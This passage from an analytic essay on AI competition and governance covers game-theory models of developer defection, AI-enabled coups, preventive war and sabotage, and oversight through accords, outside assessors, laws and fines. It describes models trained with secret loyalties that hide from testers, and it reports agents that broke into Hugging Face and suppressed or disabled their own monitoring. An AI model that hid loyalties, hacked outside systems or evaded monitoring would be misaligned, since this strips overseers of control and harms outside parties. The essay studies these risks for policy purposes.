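The company does better by continuing to cooperate. With these payoffs, that remains true for any discount factor above 0.5.

Now suppose that defection has a 10% chance of winning a permanent prize, such as control of a whole industry. The prize arrives in the second period, is worth 200 at that point, and replaces all later earnings. Without the prize, the company gets 1 per period from then on, which is worth 10 at that point. Defecting is now worth

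5 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 10) = 5 + 0.9 × 29 = 31.1.

Defecting has become slightly better than cooperating. The two are equal when the chance of the prize is about 9.4%.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on several assumptions, including that rivals notice a defection after one period and punish it forever. If they took seven periods to notice, defecting would be worth 30.9 even without a prize. Slower detection makes secret internal use more tempting than cutting off a rival, which everybody sees at once.

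The company also trusts the others not to defect first. If it instead expects a 10% chance in each period that one of them will end the cooperation, leaving it with a payoff of 1 per period, cooperating is worth only 20.5. A 3.8% chance of the prize is then enough to make defection the better choice.

The game also leaves out the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that defecting adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe that the company values at −200. With the 10% chance of the prize, defecting is then worth 29.2, so cooperating is again the better choice. A company that takes this risk seriously may therefore cooperate when a more confident company with the same rivals would defect.

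A developer that defects probably has very little chance of gaining a lasting lead while the top models change places every few weeks. That chance would rise if one company's AI began to speed up the company's own research faster than rivals could match. Several companies might then decide at about the same time that cooperation was no longer in their interest, even after years of good behavior by all of them.

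### Using the lead to take power

A developer that defected could gain political as well as commercial power. If its AI could do most office work, the company might take over its customers' markets and become so important to the economy that no government would dare to discipline it. Planned Obsolescence warns that if the police and the military also depended on that AI, and it was loyal to the company's chief executive instead of the legal chain of command, the government would be relying on something like foreign double agents.

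Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this idea in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing power has always required soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the state running, and engineers to maintain weapons and communications. Coups can fail when enough of these people refuse. If AI systems can do their jobs, a small group may no longer need their consent. Davidson and his coauthors identify three main ways this could happen.

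AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader. A president might replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey even the president's illegal orders. A company would have to build these systems or allow others to adapt them, but it wouldn't have to defect.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. Suppose Alder's chief executive and two engineers train the company's model to protect their interests while appearing to obey everyone else. The model could pass this loyalty on to its successors, like any other hidden aim. Several years later, the army, the police and the tax office all use systems descended from it. The three conspirators may never need anyone else's help. Testers would have to find a loyalty that the model hides until the conspirators need it.

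Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. They might use millions of copies to plan strategy, break into computer systems, influence politicians or design weapons, while everyone else has much weaker systems. A leading developer would bring this about directly if it stopped releasing models and used its best one in-house.

One objection is that the argument holds only if one company has a very large lead or others depend heavily on it. Current leads are short, and a rival's AI might detect the plot or defend its targets. But a short lead could grow quickly if AI speeds up research, and a hidden loyalty spread through many institutions could still help the company after it lost its lead.

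Another doubt is that armed forces often adopt technology slowly, and they can test systems, buy from several suppliers and keep people in charge of weapons. Davidson and his coauthors can answer that competition between countries will push armed forces to give AI more control. How strong that pressure becomes depends on how much better AI is than people, and on whether commanders trust it.

The conspirators would also need reliable AI. Training is imprecise, so a secret loyalty might disappear when others retrain the model, or show up during a routine test. An AI capable of taking over a country for its owners might have its own aims and take over for itself. To govern a country after breaking into its computers, the conspirators would still need people to run the power stations and drive the trucks until robots can do most physical work, and those people could refuse to cooperate.

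No coup of this kind has happened, so history is little help in estimating how likely one is. It still seems right that the fewer people a government or company needs, the fewer can stop it by refusing to cooperate. It is much less certain that AI will replace enough of those people before others have comparable systems.

A company might do some of the same things for safety. It might give only thirty people access to a dangerous model because each extra user makes theft more likely, and a government might ask the company to keep the model secret from foreign spies. It would then matter whether anyone outside the thirty could see what those users asked the model to do, and whether the model would refuse an illegal order from the chief executive. A company worried only about theft could let a few cleared inspectors read the records of those requests without making the model much easier to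 steal.

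## How could a shift in AI power lead to conflict between states?

If one country's developers pull far ahead, another government might launch a preventive attack rather than wait to see how that country uses its advantage. A preventive attack is one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why even sensible leaders might go to war, and several writers on AI have built on his argument.

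War is puzzling because it destroys things both sides want. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives the example of a state with an 80% chance of beating its neighbor. Both states would do better to split what they are disputing roughly 80 to 20 without fighting. Fearon found two main reasons why they might not. Each state may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and have reasons to lie about them. Or the states may find a deal they both like but be unable to commit to it. The post claims that both problems, especially the second, create a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence.

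### Why a weakening state might fight now

Both states would like a deal in which the rising state promises not to exploit its future strength. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know that nothing will hold the rising state to that promise once it is dominant. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

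To see when this happens, suppose two states share something worth 1 unit a year, such as control of a trade route. The declining state would win a war today with probability p and a war next year with probability p′. The winner keeps the whole stake forever, but the war costs each side a share c of the stake every year. Both states value each year's payoff at δ times the same payoff one year earlier. For the declining state, fighting now is worth

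(p − c) + δ(p − c) + δ²(p − c) + … = (p − c)/(1 − δ).

If it waits, the most that the rising state can give it this year is the entire stake. From next year on, the rising state only has to give it what it could get by fighting then, which is p′ − c a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ(p′ − c)/(1 − δ).

Peace holds if waiting can be worth at least as much as fighting. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

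p − c ≤ (1 − δ) + δ(p′ − c).

With p = 0.5, c = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, fighting now is worth 4 units to the declining state, and peace holds only if p′ is at least about 0.43. The table shows how much the rising state would have to give the declining state to keep it from fighting.

| Chance of winning falls from 0.5 to | Time the fall takes | Payment needed, as a share of the stake for that time | Can peace hold? |
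|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | One year | 85% | Yes |
| 0.433 | One year | 100% | Only just |
| 0.10 | One year | 400% | No |
| 0.45 | Five weeks | 535% | No |

In the third row, the rising state would have to hand over four years' worth of the stake in one year. It can't do that, and the declining state has no reason to believe a promise to hand over the rest later. But if the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.1 in eight yearly steps of 0.05, the rising state can hand over enough at every step.

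The last row has the same small drop as the first, but over five weeks instead of a year, which raises δ for the period to 0.99. The rising state can then offer only five weeks' worth of the stake. So small steps keep the peace only if they are also slow. If AI progress speeds up, a developer that releases a slightly better model every few weeks could shift the balance of power as dangerously as one that makes a single large jump.

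The exact threshold depends on which state keeps the savings from avoiding war. The condition above assumes that the rising state keeps all of them. In Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps the savings and gets p′ + c a year. With the numbers used here, it would then prefer to fight only if its chance of winning were going to fall below about 0.23 in a year. A fall to 0.1 would still lead to war.

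Powell also discusses states that bargain over something that is itself a source of power, such as territory. Fearon had shown that if each concession changes the military balance only slightly, the stronger state keeps making small demands, the other keeps accepting them, and they never fight. But if one piece of territory is a mountain pass that gives its owner a sudden advantage, the state that holds it may fight to keep it. AI development could contain a similar point, for instance when AI becomes able to do all AI research by itself. Taking small steps before and after that point would not make reaching it any less dangerous.

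### What rivals can see

A declining state reacts to the shift it expects, which may differ from the real one. Suppose its chance of winning will really fall only from 0.5 to 0.45 over a year, so peace should hold. But the state can't see inside the other's laboratories, and it suspects that a hidden model will cut its chance to 0.1. In the example, it prefers to fight if it thinks this is more than about 5% likely. If it keeps the savings from peace, as in Powell's version, the threshold is just over 60%. So a small suspicion can be enough for war, but only if the declining state also expects to do badly in later bargaining.

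Public releases can reduce such suspicion because a released model shows that its developer has reached at least that level, but it doesn't show how much further the developer has gone. If the public gets a slightly better model every few months while the gap between public and internal models grows, foreign governments may think power is shifting slowly when it is shifting fast. They might then find out suddenly, with little time left to act. For small steps to reassure them, a company's internal models must also advance in small steps, and other governments need a way to verify this. A public release can also slow the shift itself, because a rival's researchers can use the new model.

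Knowing more about a rival doesn't always make peace more likely. Powell points out that Britain became surer of Hitler's aims, and so more willing to fight, after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. If inspectors found that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, their report would confirm the reason for an attack.

### The case for an American lead

Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to win the race to superintelligence by a wide margin. He argues in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of a few years could overcome even nuclear deterrence. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones might sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

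He thinks China is still in the race. In a decade, it built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and the largest data centers need enormous amounts of power. It could also steal American algorithms or a finished model.

Aschenbrenner has little faith in an arms-control treaty for AI. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could safely agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so a cheater would have gained little. If a lead of a few months in AI is enough to decide the contest, a state could win it by cheating. He would therefore have the United States build its lead first and negotiate afterwards. Once its victory was clear, the United States would offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread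 of dangerous technology.

This offer is weak because a rising state can't bind itself to keep such a promise. The more complete the American advantage, the less China could do if the United States later changed its mind. China would also have to accept the offer while it could still attack. Aschenbrenner wants to make the offer partly to avoid a last-ditch attempt at sabotage, and he expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous" at the beginning.

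He can reply that a close race would be dangerous too, because neither side would have time for safety. The losses from a war between nuclear powers would also be far greater than the 10% in the example. If c is 0.4, fighting now is worth only 0.1 a year to the declining state, which is as good as having the whole stake for one year and nothing afterwards. This is a strong reply to the fear of all-out war, as long as losing the race wouldn't also mean losing something beyond the stake, such as national independence. It is weaker against the fear of a limited attack, in which the attacker might lose very little.

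### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) take the premises of people who want to race to superintelligence and ask what else follows from them, without trying to settle whether superintelligence would be decisive. A race makes sense only if superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and governments understand this. If both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack its data centers or chip factories before the project was finished, hoping to keep the war limited.

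Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States could race without much risk of war:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means. But then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- It might hide how far it had got. This would be hard, because a rival could watch its construction, energy use, supply chains and researchers.
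- Its rivals might believe that they could still win. But the race would then be close, and the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

The same premises make two other dangers worse. An AI that could defeat any army would be a disaster if its makers lost control of it, and because it improved so fast, they would have had little time to learn how to control it. If they did keep control, the few people in charge would have as large an advantage over their own country as over foreign ones.

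Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is at least one in nine. Even monitoring that is far from perfect could therefore be good enough.

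That result depends on valuing a win alone at 2. A government that was confident of controlling superintelligence might value it at 12. It would then do better by racing, whatever the other side did. Monitoring could not build trust, because each side would know that the other wanted to cheat. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore partly about how likely a winner is to keep control and how much it would gain. Katzke and Futerman also accept that a state may knowingly take a terrible risk. For example, the United States may build superintelligence despite seeing a 10% chance of disaster if it sees a 20% chance that China will otherwise build it.

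Their argument gives some support to incremental development. If capability rises gradually, they expect other states to keep up or step in before anyone has a decisive advantage, which weakens the main reason for racing. But a history of small steps will not reassure a government that expects a sudden jump.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a different way to keep the peace. They argue that states will sabotage any rival AI project that seems likely to give its owner control over everyone else, and that if every state expects this, none will attempt such a project. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already exists.

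A state would start with spying. It could then use hackers or bribed employees to secretly damage a training run. It could also openly attack a data center's cooling or power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think defense is impractical. Building a data center underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

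Sabotage gives the declining state a way to keep its chance of winning a war from falling without having to fight one. The threat of sabotage also gives the leading state a reason to advance in steps that don't alarm anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, to build large data centers far from cities, and to let inspectors distinguish ordinary AI services from bids for dominance. They see the standoff as a way to gain time for such arrangements and don't think it should last for decades.

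A state might not know when to act. Hendrycks and colleagues consider spying easy, since one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would expose most companies. But Miles Brundage, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that outsiders could tell from visible signs alone whether computing power has a civilian or a military use. A satellite photo of a data center can't show whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. Spying will also get harder if companies protect their models better, as many people want them to.

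Even with good information about a rival's AI progress, a state would have to decide how much progress justifies an attack. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a bid for dominance through AI could consist of many ordinary improvements, none large enough to justify attacking. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest one fairly clear line, fully autonomous AI research, which they distinguish from today's AI-assisted research. But a company could approach that line gradually by removing people from one task after another. Deterrence could still work without an exact line if the leader in AI is cautious, because not knowing when its rivals will act gives it a reason to stay well away. A bolder leader may keep testing how far it can go.

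Sabotage could also escalate. Under MAIM, a state must strike before its rival's project succeeds, so a false alarm leads to an attack. Under nuclear deterrence, a state that is unsure what its rival is doing can wait, because it can still retaliate after an attack. Hackers might also hit a hospital's computers along with the project, or the victim might mistake the sabotage for the start of a war. In Powell's model, no peaceful division is safe if a state's chance of winning is sufficiently higher when it strikes first than when it is struck. If war destroys 10% of the stake, a difference of about 11 percentage points is enough.

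One reply to concerns about escalation is that states can agree on the steps of escalation beforehand and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. But it is hard to keep sabotage secret and also deter the developer. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable, which can make sabotage look like bad luck. A developer that blames bad luck will try again. To deter it, the saboteur has to reveal that the failure was deliberate, and the developer may then retaliate.

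Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a state would have so little to lose from some attacks on AI projects that it might try them even with a tiny chance of success. States might then constantly sabotage each other's ordinary AI projects instead of settling into a stable standoff.

### Would better AI win a war?

The arguments for racing and for sabotage both assume that superior AI would bring military dominance. Fearon himself disputes this in the same collection, at least for states with nuclear weapons. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. An AI-driven economic boom in another country wouldn't change that.

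A state could escape nuclear retaliation only with a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or with a nearly perfect defense. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to succeed without a rehearsal, so even a superintelligence couldn't be confident that the strike would work. The rival could add decoys, keep its command systems off the internet and choose its plans at random. If missile defenses became excellent, the rival could instead smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's cities.

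Aschenbrenner would answer that this underestimates decades of progress packed into a few years, including weapons nobody has thought of yet. Fearon replies that policy is hard to discuss sensibly if we assume AI could have any power we can imagine. On that assumption, the only rational course would be to destroy all work on such AI everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing would make little sense, because we couldn't trust even our own leaders with the result. He also points out that armies need time to turn a good idea into factories, equipment and trained soldiers, and that rivals would use this time to respond.

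I find Fearon's argument more persuasive about conquest than about smaller conflicts.

He accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that its opponent values less than survival. For example, better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. His reassurance also doesn't cover countries without nuclear weapons, which must rely on their own armies or on an ally.

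Leaders also have to believe Fearon's argument. Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. If a government wrongly believes its rival is about to neutralize its nuclear weapons, it may still attack. Fearon's argument could therefore help prevent a war by persuading governments that they can safely wait, especially if they also make their nuclear forces harder to destroy.

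### Misjudged strength

States can also end up at war because they disagree about who is stronger. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders refused to compromise because they were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at about 50%. Fearon explains that Japan couldn't easily correct the mistake, because Russia would have had no reason to believe a boast about the quality of Japan's army, and proof might have revealed Japan's plans.

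A government can claim to have a powerful unreleased AI model when it doesn't, or hide one that it has. Releasing the model would be convincing evidence of its abilities, but would also give rivals something to study and copy. A demonstration for foreign officials would reveal less, though they might suspect a trick.

Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether faster AI development is more dangerous. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. The worked condition partly supports Brundage, since a faster shift is harder to compensate for. But Kreps is right that a slow, secret race could leave rivals guessing for years. States have gone to war after misjudging each other's strength, but the claim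 that hidden AI models could cause such a war is still only an argument.

### Theft and sabotage

Theft of AI technology has a longer record than attacks on AI projects. Aschenbrenner mentions criminals who hacked the chip maker Nvidia and stole design secrets, and a Chinese citizen indicted in the United States on charges of stealing from Google, apparently including designs for an AI chip. Katzke and Futerman warn that a rival state could steal a finished model, and note that secrets leaked to the Soviet Union even from the Manhattan Project.

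Theft of a model could cause a crisis if the victim retaliated, or if the thief ran the model with fewer precautions. But it can also make a preventive attack less likely, because a state that can catch up by stealing has less reason to attack. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let American companies go first and copy what works. Katzke and Futerman therefore see a dilemma for an American project, which needs good security to keep its lead but may provoke an attack if its security is excellent. Models still need protection, since criminals could steal them too, but a government that improves security should also think about how to reassure the rivals it shuts out.

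The precedents for sabotage come mostly from nuclear programs. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. Hendrycks and colleagues cite these cases to show that states will consider such attacks, but they don't describe any state sabotaging a rival's AI project.

An AI might also start a crisis that no government intended. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took a week to work out that they were probably responsible. Hugging Face is based in the United States, and no government retaliated. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might have had to decide how to respond before anyone in the United States knew what had happened.

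### Allies without access

A leading state could also create conflict by withholding its best models from allies. Suppose an ally without nuclear weapons faces a neighbor whose army uses advanced AI. If the leading state refuses to share its models, the ally will be less able to defend itself, and the neighbor may be tempted to attack. The ally could also turn to another supplier, rush to build its own system, or seek other weapons to compensate. Fearon cites Azerbaijan's early use of drones, which helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, as an example of a technological edge between states without nuclear weapons.

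Milder forms of exclusion have already occurred. Anthropic's launch partners for Mythos Preview were all based in the United States, and American export controls later interrupted access to two of its models. Neither episode led to conflict between states. The danger would be greater if an ally lost access during a military crisis and had no time to find a replacement.

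## What could keep a leading developer to the agreed steps?

A promise to release models in tested steps is worth more if outsiders can see whether the company keeps it, and still more if the company loses something by breaking it. By December 2026 the leading American developers had made several promises, let in some inspectors and become subject to a few laws, but nobody could force them to share a model they wanted to keep to themselves.

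It also matters whether a rule covers internal deployment. If a rule applies only when a company releases a model, a company that keeps its best model in-house complies without doing anything.

### Promises

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. As an example of "close", the charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise covers research as well as releases, and keeping it would reduce the pressure to cut corners near the end of a race.

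Even if OpenAI still considers itself bound, it alone decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and it can't see the rival's unreleased models. When several companies are only weeks apart, it is also unclear which should help which.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and will stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent outsider will check the monitoring again. A board committee will receive reports from both and make sure the company fixes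 any problems.

The accord at least partly covers internal deployment, because companies must also monitor their models during training. But it sets no common auditor or tests, so each company can choose its own, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The accord is also voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

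None of the four layers limits how long a company may keep a model to itself. Alder could comply fully, with excellent monitoring and an honest auditor, and still use its best model in-house for years.

In June, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to advanced models for a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order has a similar gap, because the request doesn't cover models that a company never plans to release.

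When OpenAI restructured, it also made commitments about its safety and security decisions to state attorneys general, who could take it to court. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that these commitments cover the decisions behind the breach of Hugging Face, such as how to supervise an unreleased model and how soon to resume training after an incident. If the group is right, they cover more of OpenAI's internal work than the accord does. But they apply only to OpenAI and do not cover sharing.

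### Inspectors inside the company

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, committed Anthropic to letting in outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On November 16, OpenAI announced its agreements with four organizations. Mowshowitz goes through the terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Important limit |
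|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Needs OpenAI's involvement to talk in depth with employees who are not on an approved list |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Lasts six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
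| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This right is valuable because it lets readers tell whether Apollo Research found nothing or was unable to look.

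Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let in credible outsiders. But he says the agreements give them "nothing like employee level" access, because they are short, restrict whom the assessors can talk to and don't let them read the company's internal Slack messages. He also objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge, and Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company is backing away from the pledge.

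Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint about Slack in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She thinks interviews matter because employees tell outsiders what the outsiders are missing. OpenAI answers that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the assessments. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

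Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessors' teams. Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI, but people who know the company well make similar criticisms. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalls outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access although Altman had promised much more. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. Mowshowitz fears the firings will discourage other employees from talking to assessors.

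The critics are right that OpenAI hasn't yet kept Altman's pledge of employee-like access. Companies have reasons to limit access, such as protecting trade secrets and model weights, but OpenAI could have stated them before making the pledge. Those reasons also don't explain why nobody is checking whether OpenAI keeps its commitments.

Even limited access may reveal a lot about how a model behaves, but it would reveal less about how the company uses its lead. None of the announced assessments covers how much computing power OpenAI's unreleased models use for research, which would be the best evidence that it was gaining from withholding them. Apollo Research will look for models that work against their developers' intentions, but that would not include a model that a developer had intended to be secretly loyal to the chief executive. In 2027, Transluce plans to examine how test results affect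 OpenAI's decisions to release models. That may come closer to addressing the problem of rushed releases.

An assessor also depends on the company's records. METR, for example, will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's monitoring records. According to the California lawsuit described in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Assessors who see only the records could miss such behavior, so it is important that METR is allowed to run its own experiments.

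Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at METR, describes how hard outside review can be even when companies cooperate. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR had to show in advance that each question was relevant to the risk of misaligned AI. It could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and companies could remove information before METR discussed the answers more widely. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door.

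### What the laws cover

Laws apply to companies whether or not they volunteer. But *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act could delay public release without restricting internal use. The table shows what triggers each law's main duties.

| Law | Main duty | Trigger | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a report on catastrophic risks and testing | Public release of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, by a developer with over $500 million in annual revenue | Not covered |
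| SB 53 | Give the state a confidential summary of risks from internal use | Every quarter | Covered |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar duties to SB 53 | Similar triggers | Covered by confidential summaries |
| EU AI Act | Notify regulators, test the model, reduce serious risks and secure it | Offering a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in the EU | Largely outside these duties if the model is only for the company's own research and development |

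The essay is right that release triggers the more demanding duties. SB 53 requires Alder to publish a report, which journalists and rivals can criticize, only if it releases the model. In Europe, Alder could use a model to build its successor before offering either to customers.

But these laws probably don't delay releases much. A company that has already tested its model can write a report fairly quickly. The 2026 delays whose causes are known came from the companies' own decisions, export controls and customer approvals. Weakening the rules for release would do little to narrow the internal-public gap and would give the public less information. Strengthening the rules for internal use would be a better way to remove the difference.

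SB 53 also makes some promises enforceable. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers internal use, and California can fine them for not following it. They can still drop a pledge by changing the framework, but they must publish the change and their reasons. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which could help expose secret internal use.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that such requirements have enough force. Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. Mowshowitz expects companies to write one version for the law and another "for real" if necessary. A company could then put its boldest promises in the document that the state can't enforce. He has found companies' risk reports very useful so far, but thinks a company could game the requirement if it wanted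 to.

### When harm comes before release

California has also used older laws against OpenAI. On November 16, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over the breach of Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI's internal testing created a public nuisance and that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta counts 80 known incidents and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

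California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026).

The case weakens the claim in *Beware delaying public deployment* that liability mainly discourages release. OpenAI's agents harmed an outsider during internal testing, and the company is now being sued for it. If California wins, developers will have a stronger reason to contain models they haven't released. But the suit came four months after the breach, and someone has to know about a harm before suing over it. Liability also wouldn't stop a company from quietly using a well-contained model to build a decisive lead.

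### Could fines be large enough?

A fine deters a company only if it costs more than the company expects to gain by defecting. In the earlier example of repeated cooperation, keeping to the steps was worth 30 units, while defecting with a 10% chance of a lasting prize was worth 31.1. An expected fine of just over 1.1 units, a little more than a third of the company's normal earnings in one period, would therefore be enough.

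If the chance of the prize rises to 20%, defecting is worth

5 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 10) = 48.2.

The expected fine now has to exceed 18.2 units, or six periods' earnings. If inspectors catch only half of breaches, the fine itself has to exceed twelve periods' earnings.

SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows up to $3 million for a repeated violation. The EU AI Act allows fines on developers of such models of up to 3% of their worldwide annual sales, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. A fine of that size could influence an ordinary product launch, but it is small compared with the value of controlling a whole industry. A company that had won such control might also be able to avoid the fine, so a government that fears this outcome needs to be able to stop the company before it gains control.

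### A power to block models

Amodei proposes a federal law with several of the missing measures, including mandatory outside testing and a government power to block the training, internal use or release of dangerous models. In the passages that Lifland quotes, he would require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to let embedded evaluators check their safety practices. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

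Unlike SB 53's fines, this power could stop a dangerous model from building its successor. It would also close the loophole for models that a company never releases. But it would only let the government block a model's use, not make a company share it. If Alder's private model is safe, the government would have no reason to block it, and Alder could keep using it to increase its lead. Patel's waiting period, which starts only when the public gets access, deals with this problem more directly.

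Lifland supports the power to block, though he expects disputes over its use, because companies can't be trusted to weigh the public's interests against their own. He would put more emphasis on limiting the computing power companies can use for AI research. Such a limit might be easier to enforce, since inspectors would measure how companies use their computers instead of predicting what a model might do. But a company could still disguise research as ordinary service to customers.

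Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks regulating frontier companies with "armies of lawyers" would let them write the rules and keep others out, as Freedom Bunker reports.

Whether his worry about entrenchment is justified depends on the rule. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small startup doesn't need a large legal department to comply. A waiting period for the most capable models would hold back the leader more than a company that is still catching up. A license to train any large model would be more likely to protect the leaders, because they would already have the staff, safety records and government contacts.

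Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer. An administration could approve models from companies it likes and delay their rivals' models. It could also block a model for the public while keeping access for its own agencies, which would increase the danger of a coup. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. Published reasons, deadlines and court appeals would also help. So would a rule that officials can't use a model in ways they have forbidden to its developer.

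### Agreements between states

A national law can't reassure a foreign government that fears the country as a whole. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents.

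On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control.

The alert channel could help American officials explain an accidental break-in by AI agents before Beijing mistook it for an attack. But the plans Bessent described didn't include inspections or limits on either country's AI. China also learns nothing from pre-release testing about models that American companies use only internally. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

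### Guarantees built into hardware

More fundamentally, a rising state can't easily bind itself to share its gains later. In theory, hardware could enforce part of such a promise. Researchers have proposed chips with secure components that allow certain operations only if the right parties have digitally signed their approval. This use of the chips is still a design for future agreements, not an established safeguard.

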